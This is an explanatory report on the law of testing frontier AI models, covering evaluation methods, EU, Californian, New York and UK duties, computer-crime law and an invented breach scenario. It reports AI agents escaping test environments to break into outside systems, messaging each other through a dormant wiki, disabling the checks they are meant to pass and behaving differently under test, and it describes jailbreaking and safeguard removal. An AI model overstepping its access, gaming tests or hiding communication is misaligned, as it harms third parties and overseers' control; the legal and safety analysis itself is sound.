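# Legal questions in evaluating and testing frontier AI models

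## How frontier models are tested and where the law enters

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Definitions of the cutoff vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model no more than a year behind the best, while statutes set their own thresholds. The developer is the company that trains the model and controls access to it. Before and after release, developers and several kinds of outsiders test frontier models for unwanted behavior and for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon.

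This testing needs permission, exposes confidential technology to outsiders, and sometimes involves personal data or hazardous information. The legal questions became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI, and then Anthropic in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), disclosed that models under test had broken into other organizations' systems.

### The parts of an evaluation

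An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the filters and monitoring that limit misuse of a released model. The simplest evaluation is a list of questions with an answer key. Evaluations of agents raise harder legal questions. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take actions over many steps without a person approving each one.

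The capture-the-flag exercise is a standard format in cybersecurity testing. Testers build a small computer network, hide a piece of secret text (the flag) on one of the computers, and instruct the agent to break in and retrieve it. The task consists of that instruction and the condition for success, which here is capturing the flag. The test environment is the computers and network on which the exercise runs. Testers intend it to be closed off from outside systems, though not always completely. For an exercise in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, turned on internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI (2026), one of whose models was being tested, reports that the instructions named the networks to attack and several systems that were off limits.

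An AI agent is a model plus the software that gives it instructions and passes its commands to tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test result as measuring the two together. The same model can also perform differently depending on which company hosts it, so *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to record the model version, the host and all the relevant settings. That guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. A contract that identifies the tested model only by its brand name leaves room for dispute about what the result applies to.

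The transcript is the stored record of a test run, including the model's written reasoning, its actions and the responses it received. It can differ from what happened. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end a run by writing that it has booked a flight, but the proof is a reservation in the database. If someone alleges that an agent copied a file from a server, the transcript is good evidence of the command but weaker evidence of the result, which has to be confirmed from the server's own logs.

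A grader, which may be a short program, a second AI model working from a marking scheme, or a human expert, then scores the output. Because a model's output varies from run to run, testers repeat each task, and they can combine the results in more than one way. If an agent succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding three times out of three is 0.75³, or about 42%, while its chance of succeeding at least once in three is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. For an ability such as breaking into computers, the higher figure seems the right one, since an attacker can usually try again. If a statute or contract depends on whether a model "can" do something but doesn't say how reliably, the parties are left to argue over which figure applies.

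Test scores can also understate or overstate what a model can do. Poor instructions can hide an ability, so testers put much of their effort into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model scores zero over many attempts, the task is most often broken. Scores can also be too high, because models sometimes look up the answers online or disable the checks they are supposed to pass. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that a model may behave differently when something in the task suggests a test. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, UK AISI considered the science too young for outside evaluations to certify a model as safe. A contractual promise that a model has "passed" its safety evaluations therefore gives less assurance than it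 seems to.

### Capability, behavior and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do when the tester tries to get the most out of it. A behavior test, which specialists call a "propensity" test, measures how likely the model is to act in a certain way, such as deceiving its users. A safeguard test measures how well the protections hold. Testers usually do this by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the protections fail, for example with reworded requests or long conversations that gradually wear down the limits.

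Different tests need different versions of the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, writes in its report on outside assessments that testers attacking the safeguards should have a model with representative safeguards, while testers measuring underlying capability may need one with limited safety training.

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards when measuring its capabilities, because a refusal reveals little about what the model can do. If a filter blocks a request for help with a cyberattack, the tester does not learn whether the model could have helped. Someone who later gets past the filter or steals the model will have its full capabilities to work with, so the developer needs to know how great they are before deciding how strong the safeguards must be.

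Developers can remove a model's safeguards to different degrees for testing. Filters and monitoring sit outside the model, and a developer can simply disable them. Testing without the model's training to refuse harmful requests takes a different version of the model, which developers call "helpful-only". UK AISI wants access for both kinds of testing, along with the ability to train the model further. In the tests behind Anthropic's 2026 disclosure, the filters were off but the models still had their safety training. The company accepts that such tests are safe only if the environment contains the agent, so many of the legal questions concern containment and who was responsible for it. Unless the testers record whether the safeguards were on, a later reader cannot tell whether a dangerous answer came from the product that the public uses or from a version that no customer will see.

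### Who tests, and on what legal footing

The developer has the fullest access and needs nobody's permission to test its own model on its own machines, but it does need permission for any other system its agents interact with. Its weakness is credibility. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which safety teams come under pressure to narrow their work or approve a model early to meet a launch date.

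An evaluator is an outside organization, such as METR, Apollo Research or Irregular, that tests a model by agreement with its developer. The agreement determines the evaluator's access, and the Frontier Model Forum favors limiting this to the minimum information the assessment requires, under strict rules on confidentiality and data handling. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers typically write these contracts case by case, the public rarely sees the terms, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Having permission to test protects the evaluator, but most of its other protection depends on what it negotiated.

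Government institutes also test models largely by agreement with developers. The main institute in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after release. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, often on models with reduced or removed safeguards. The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

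It is debatable how voluntary this testing remains in the United States. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Conner called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that it was still unclear which models it covered (2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

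Independent researchers test released models under the ordinary terms of service, with no other agreement with the developer. They see roughly what any customer sees, safeguards included, and can lose their accounts if a test breaks the terms. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarizes an October 2024 workshop where speakers said these researchers were worse off than people who look for security holes in ordinary software, who already had reporting channels, rewards and some legal protection. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, argued that the law needed to explicitly cover tests for bias, discrimination and harmful output, because existing protections dealt with security. Many researchers favor a safe harbor, a promise or rule that protects people from legal action if they test in good faith and within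 stated conditions.

### The bodies of law involved

Contract law makes agreed promises enforceable. In the United States it is mostly state law, and in England it is mostly law developed by judges. In both countries, a party that breaks a promise normally owes the other side enough money to leave it as well off as if the promise had been kept. A contract generally binds only the parties who made it, so a developer and an evaluator can agree on how to divide a loss between themselves, but they cannot waive the rights of a third party whose server their test damaged.

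That stranger might sue in negligence. In US states and in England, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Brundage and colleagues call the standard of care for deploying frontier AI unsettled, and the standard for testing it is not much clearer. A court could look to voluntary guidance as evidence of what careful testers do, such as the draft that NIST released for comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

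Computer-crime law protects systems against access without authorization, that is, without legally effective permission from whoever is entitled to give it. The main statutes are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 in the United Kingdom. Their offenses depend on what a person intended or knew. This requirement fits a human intruder well, but it fits less well when an AI agent chose the target itself without the knowledge of the people who started it.

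AI regulation means statutes written specifically for AI, such as the EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. Both impose obligations on developers. Some of the rules also cover testing methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

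Data protection law governs information about identifiable people. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, even copying or storing this information counts as processing and needs a legal basis. The United States has relied on state statutes and federal laws that cover particular sectors. Personal data can appear in transcripts and in human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without help from AI.

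A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects trade secrets in the United States, and national laws under a 2016 directive protect them in the EU. A developer's training methods are an obvious candidate. An evaluator's unpublished test questions may also qualify, since they become much less useful once a model has trained on them. UK AISI mentions that developers can help protect its tests by guaranteeing not to log them.

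### Civil, criminal and regulatory liability

A single event can lead to several kinds of legal consequence. In a civil case, the injured person or company sues, and a US or English court that finds the claim more likely true than not can award compensation or order the defendant to stop. In a criminal case, the state usually prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, usually including a guilty state of mind. Individuals who are convicted can go to prison. A computer intrusion can lead to both kinds of case, because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a criminal statute that also lets some victims sue.

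Regulatory liability arises when a public authority enforces a statute through fines or orders, often without having to show that anyone was harmed. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated California's new AI safety law in how it released a coding model. OpenAI disputes the allegation. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a violation could expose the company to millions of dollars in fines.

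### An invented example

In this invented case, a developer pays a 12-employee evaluator $400,000 to test an unreleased frontier model for three weeks. On day 9, an agent reaches a server belonging to a real company that has no part in the evaluation and copies 300 customer records. The locations of the developer, the evaluator and the company are left unspecified because many of the legal answers depend on them.

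Three weeks is a plausible length. UK AISI has allowed one to two weeks for a round of automated tests with its report, and several weeks for the most intensive work by human experts. The legal questions begin well before day 9:

1. Which countries' and states' laws apply, and does any of them require the developer to have the model tested or to report the results?
2. Who has to give permission for the test, apart from the developer?
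3. What does the agreement provide about the scope of the test, the state of the safeguards, insurance and each side's share of any loss?
4. Which of the developer's secrets may the evaluator's staff see, and how long may they keep them?
5. Do any of the test materials, or any of the model's answers, require a license or a security clearance?
6. What precautions must keep the agent inside the test environment, and whose job is it to check them?
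7. Once the agent has reached the company's server, has anyone committed a crime, given that no person chose the target?
8. May the evaluator open the 300 records to find out what happened, and must it delete them or preserve them?
9. Whom must the evaluator and the developer tell, and how soon?
10. Who compensates the company and its customers, and what happens if the claims exceed everything that a 12-person firm owns?
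11. Which internal messages and reports about the incident could a court later order the evaluator to hand over?
12. May the evaluator publish its findings, including what happened on day 9, if the developer objects?

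## Finding which laws require testing and reporting

Whether a law requires a developer to have a model tested, or to report what went wrong in a test, depends largely on who the developer is, how large the model is, where the developer offers it, and whether the developer has released it. The European Union requires testing of the most capable models, and its voluntary code makes outside testing the normal practice. California requires disclosure but no outside testing, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The United Kingdom has no statute on the subject and tests models by agreement with their developers.

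Because these duties fall on developers, an evaluator that finds a problem usually has no duty under AI legislation to tell a regulator. However, telling the developer can start the developer's deadline for reporting it.

### Who, how large, where and whether released

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the "provider", the company that develops a general-purpose model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. For a frontier model, this is normally the developer. A company that heavily modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the new version. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

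California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also has a revenue threshold. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one whose combined revenue with its affiliates was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), as amended in 2026, uses the same figure.

All three laws measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, although the provider can contest this and the Commission can designate smaller models. The California and New York thresholds are 10²⁶. A common estimate for a standard language model is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with 200 billion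 parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) operations, or 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold but well below the American ones.

A law can apply to a developer that has no offices in the jurisdiction. The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, so a Californian developer that sells access to customers in France has to comply. The RAISE Act will cover frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

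Laws differ in how they treat a model's release. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model. Giving an unreleased model to someone mainly for evaluation does not trigger this requirement, because the law's definition of "deploy" excludes it. Whether the AI Act applies before release is disputed, as described below.

### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the AI Act, which is in force, applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page defines systemic risks as those that are specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. Providers must evaluate these models, including by red teaming, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 55 does not specify who carries out the evaluation.

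The details are in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can also show compliance in other ways. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed the code, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under these rules. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to revise the threshold.

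That chapter, available in English on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, commits each signatory to a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. The assessment must cover at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Earlier in development, signatories can use lighter tests, such as automated ones.

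As part of the full assessment, qualified and independent outside evaluators must test the model in addition to the developer's own staff. There are two exceptions:

- **The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.** The signatory must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, its benchmark scores must be no higher than the earlier model's, and there must be no other known difference that would materially raise the risk. The earlier model must itself have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code. A cheaper version of an existing model might qualify. A new model at the frontier normally would not, because its scores are higher.
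- **The signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator.** It must have searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It can then go ahead without outside testing, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The test in the invented example might fall short of the Code. It lasts three weeks, or 15 business days, while the Code gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods. The evaluator must also be financially independent of the developer, and a $400,000 fee could raise doubts about that if it makes up most of a 12-person firm's income for the year. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*), so the contract has to define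 it.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, a year after they began to apply. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, still prefers to begin with informal discussions about compliance. If those are not enough, it can demand information, evaluate the model, require the provider to reduce the risks, and have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

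An official evaluation can check compliance or investigate systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which is in force, sets out the procedure. The Commission must specify the access it needs and set a deadline. It can ask for the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), its source code, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the officials' actions, as far as the evaluation requires.

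The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this work. It must first consider whether they have had contracts with the developer, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. An evaluator that depends on work for developers may therefore find it harder to get appointed.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A developer with turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Grounds for a fine include supplying misleading information and refusing access for an evaluation, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

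Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. In urgent cases, if a first look at the evidence shows an infringement, the Commission can take interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Article 2(6) also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

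*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that several lawyers believe these provisions put the 2026 break-ins out of the Commission's reach. Their argument starts from the ordinary meaning of "testing". Recital 25, an introductory passage that courts can use to interpret the Act, supports them because it states that the Act should not apply to product-oriented testing before release, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's site. The law's structure also supports their argument. Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel describes the AI Act as "product legislation" in an interview with Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. A recall, for example, makes little sense for a product that is not on sale.

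The Commission takes the opposite view, and told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Article 55 gives this view some support, because the risks that providers must assess include those from "the development" of a model as well as from its release and use. A provider also has to alert the Commission once it knows that a model in development will be among the most advanced, which can be long before release.

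Developers could reply that those provisions apply only to models that eventually reach the market. On that reading, a company must have managed a model's risks during development if it releases the model, but has no duty if it never does. The Commission could object that this would leave the most dangerous models unregulated whenever a developer chose not to release them.

The exception for real-world testing may help the Commission less than it seems to. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data. Testers who meant to keep an agent in a closed environment did not set up such a trial, even if the agent got out. The Commission's argument is stronger when testers deliberately gave the agent live internet access.

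The exclusion in Article 2(8) may also depend on whether the developer was already using the model internally. Apollo Research, an evaluator, reads the article as covering only the time before any deployment, inside or outside the company. On that reading, the exclusion would no longer apply if the developer's engineers already rely on the model for their daily work. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a longer memorandum, sets out four ways the Act could cover internal use, along with the objections to them. One difficulty is that the Act's provision on scope refers to "placing on the market" general-purpose models and does not mention using them internally.

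This matters for the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to the OpenAI report quoted by Andrš (2026) in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume the Act does not apply to such models.

The wording of Article 2(8) seems to favor the developer if nobody has used the model outside testing. The Commission has a stronger case if staff were already using the model for other work, or if a released model was involved in the incident. The EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

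### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has already acted on its broader reading. According to Soares, the Commission had acknowledged by September 2026 that OpenAI failed to file a report that the AI Act required about an incident in May. In that incident, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission's position assumes that the Act covers at least some incidents during testing.

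In October, Constantin's *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. According to the article, both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission wanted more detail on the break-ins and whether they had affected any organizations in the EU.

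As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings and was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Unnamed people familiar with the matter expected proceedings in December or January. They said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption.

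### California and New York

SB 53, which is in force, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including how it uses third parties to do so. When it releases a new frontier model, the developer must summarize its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

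A developer could comply with SB 53's disclosure requirement by reporting that no outside evaluator took part. But the law also penalizes a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so if the developer promises outside testing there, the state attorney general can enforce the promise.

The complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 concerned a promise of this sort. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk, and that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Vague drafting can create a legal problem even when the law is clear. SB 53 also contains rules on misleading statements and whistleblowers, which matter mainly when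 a developer publishes its results.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amended version closely follows SB 53, requiring publication and incident reports but no outside testing. It sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's and allows higher penalties for repeat violations.

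### Federal law in the United States

No federal statute requires a developer to have a frontier model tested before release. The June 2026 executive order and CAISI's testing agreements both depend on the developer's cooperation. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill proposed in July 2026, would add a power to intervene in an emergency. It would allow the Department of Homeland Security to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026).

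Another question is whether federal law preempts, or overrides, state law. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order alone cannot repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Blocking them would take an act of Congress or a court ruling that they conflict with the Constitution or existing federal law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

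### The United Kingdom

No UK statute requires developers to have frontier models tested or to publish the results. UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no statutory power to demand access to a model. It tests models under agreements with developers, which a government department can make under its ordinary power to enter into contracts. A developer that refuses may damage its relations with the government, but UK AISI cannot fine it.

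General laws still apply to an incident during a test. The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), for example, requires organizations to report many breaches of personal data, whether or not AI was involved.

### Reporting deadlines compared

| Rule and status | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
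| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; other serious harm | Same | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively after the developer learns that its model was involved | None of its own; the AI Act's fines apply if the conduct also breaks the Act |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers |
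| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| UK GDPR (in force) | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Information Commissioner | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

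The AI Act sets no number of days for reporting (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*), so the Code's deadlines are the best available guide to what "undue delay" means. The Code's categories can be hard to apply. In 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. This was not clearly a security breach or a serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI filed a report, but a Commission spokesman would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

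Even a cybersecurity breach may not have to be reported as a serious incident. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, but its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. A developer could therefore argue that it need not report a breach that causes no lasting damage. The Commission could answer that the Code expressly mentions cyberattacks and calls for an interpretation that serves its purpose.

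California's definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower. It covers four situations:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

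Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in September that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like the wiki incident. Judging by the text of SB 53, they probably would not cover most break-ins either.

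### The deadlines in the invented example

In the invented example, the agent copied 300 customer records from a company's server on day 9. Suppose the evaluator notices this in a transcript on day 11 and tells the developer on day 12. The developer has signed the EU Code, intends to sell the model in Europe, and is large enough for the American laws to apply. The model exceeds every size threshold.

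If the Code's rule on serious cybersecurity breaches applies, the developer must send the AI Office its first report by day 17, five days after it learned of its model's involvement. If the event counts only as a breach of rights protected by EU law, for example because of the customers' personal data, the deadline is day 27. The developer can leave the full analysis of causes out of this first report. While the incident remains unresolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, so if it first reports on day 17, its next report is due by day 45. If the developer resolves the incident on day 60, its final report is due by day 120.

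These dates assume that the AI Act applies. The developer could argue that Article 2(8) excludes the break-in because it happened while the developer was testing the unreleased model. The Code commits signatories to reporting throughout a model's life, but it is voluntary, so the Commission can impose a fine only if the developer also broke the Act. A developer gives up little by reporting anyway, because under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

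In California, the developer probably has nothing to report. SB 53 can apply to unreleased models, but nobody died or was injured, and 300 copied records are far from a catastrophe as the law defines it. The developer could have to report if the agent had hidden the break-in from the developer's monitoring, but only if this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe and the test was not designed to provoke deception. If the developer discovered the deception on day 12, it would then have until day 27 to report it. Under New York's law, the developer would have until day 15 if the test took place in 2027.

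If the company that owns the server is in the UK and first hears of the break-in at noon on day 12, it must separately notify the Information Commissioner by noon on day 15, unless the breach is unlikely to put its customers at risk. This duty applies whatever the model's size and whether or not anyone has released it.

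## Getting permission to test

A law that requires a developer to test its model does not give anyone else permission to test it. An evaluator has its contract with the developer, but an independent researcher has only the terms of service, which often prohibit the kind of testing that finds problems.

Suppose a university researcher in Ohio pays $20 a month for a chatbot and wants to find out whether role-play prompts can make it give landlords racially biased advice. Direct requests fail, so she writes a script to send 5,000 reworded versions. After 1,200, the developer suspends her account. She opens a second account and finishes the test. She has almost certainly broken her contract, and whether she has also broken a hacking law depends mostly on her use of the second account.

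### Terms of service and suspended accounts

Terms of service are a contract between the developer and each user, and they usually include a usage policy that lists forbidden inputs and outputs. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt to get around the model's safeguards. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), the rules for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not allow jailbreaking even for research into threats to US national security.

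A developer that sued over the breach would normally have to prove a loss to recover much money, and a few thousand prompts cost it very little. Suspending the account is cheaper than going to court. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so it is hard to tell how common these cases are.

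In one reported case, an artist tested whether Midjourney, an image generator, plagiarized existing images. The company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or refund, costing the artist hundreds of dollars. Bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. A suspension can also halt a researcher's other projects if they depend on the same account.

### Unauthorized access under the CFAA

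The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), in force since 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. The statute does not define "authorization", and for years courts disagreed about whether people lost it by breaking a website's or an employer's rules.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access. A person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as files, folders or databases, and an improper purpose alone is not enough. The Court described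 this as a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, meaning that a person either can or cannot access a given part of the computer.

A jailbreak prompt looks lawful under that test. The researcher is allowed to send prompts, and she gets back newly generated text that did not come from a closed part of the server. The developer could reply that its filter is a gate and that she got through it. That argument seems weak when the output is biased housing advice, but it would be much stronger if her prompt made the chatbot output another customer's conversations. *Van Buren* left open whether a gate has to be technical, like a password, or can be a term in a contract.

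The second account is riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA. But it found that Power Ventures violated the act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. An automatic suspension notice is less explicit than a lawyer's letter, but a developer could argue that both withdraw permission. The ruling does not bind courts in Ohio, although AI developers' terms often require disputes to be heard in California.

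To sue under the CFAA, a developer usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The reasonable cost of responding to a violation counts, so 40 hours of engineers' time at $150 an hour, or $6,000, might be enough.

A defendant with a good defense under the CFAA can still lose for breach of contract. The data company hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles, and in 2022 the same appeals court found serious questions about whether this violated the CFAA. A lower court later ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

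### What the Justice Department's policy protects

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy, which still applied in January 2026, defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The work must be designed to avoid harm, and the researcher must use the results mainly to promote security or safety. The department also said that breaking an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough on its own for federal charges.

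The statement about terms of service helps the researcher in Ohio. The protection for security research may not, because biased advice to landlords is not a security flaw in the usual sense. Ilona Cohen is chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programs that pay people for reporting flaws. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, she said that the department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". According to Princeton CITP, at the October 2024 workshop on outside evaluations Cohen used "AI security" for protecting AI systems from the outside world and "AI safety" for protecting the outside world from AI. By that distinction, a test for bias is closer to safety than to security.

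The policy also binds only federal prosecutors, so a developer can still sue, and a state prosecutor can still use the state's own computer-crime law. The Justice Department can change the policy without asking Congress.

### Section 1201 and the Copyright Office's 2024 decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US federal law, prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The software behind a chatbot can be such a work. A copyright owner who sues can ask for $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention without proving any loss. If a researcher sent 5,000 prompts and each counted as a separate act, the minimum would be $1 million.

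Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights. One exemption already covers good-faith security research. For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too. The Justice Department's computer-crime section wrote to stress the value of AI safety research.

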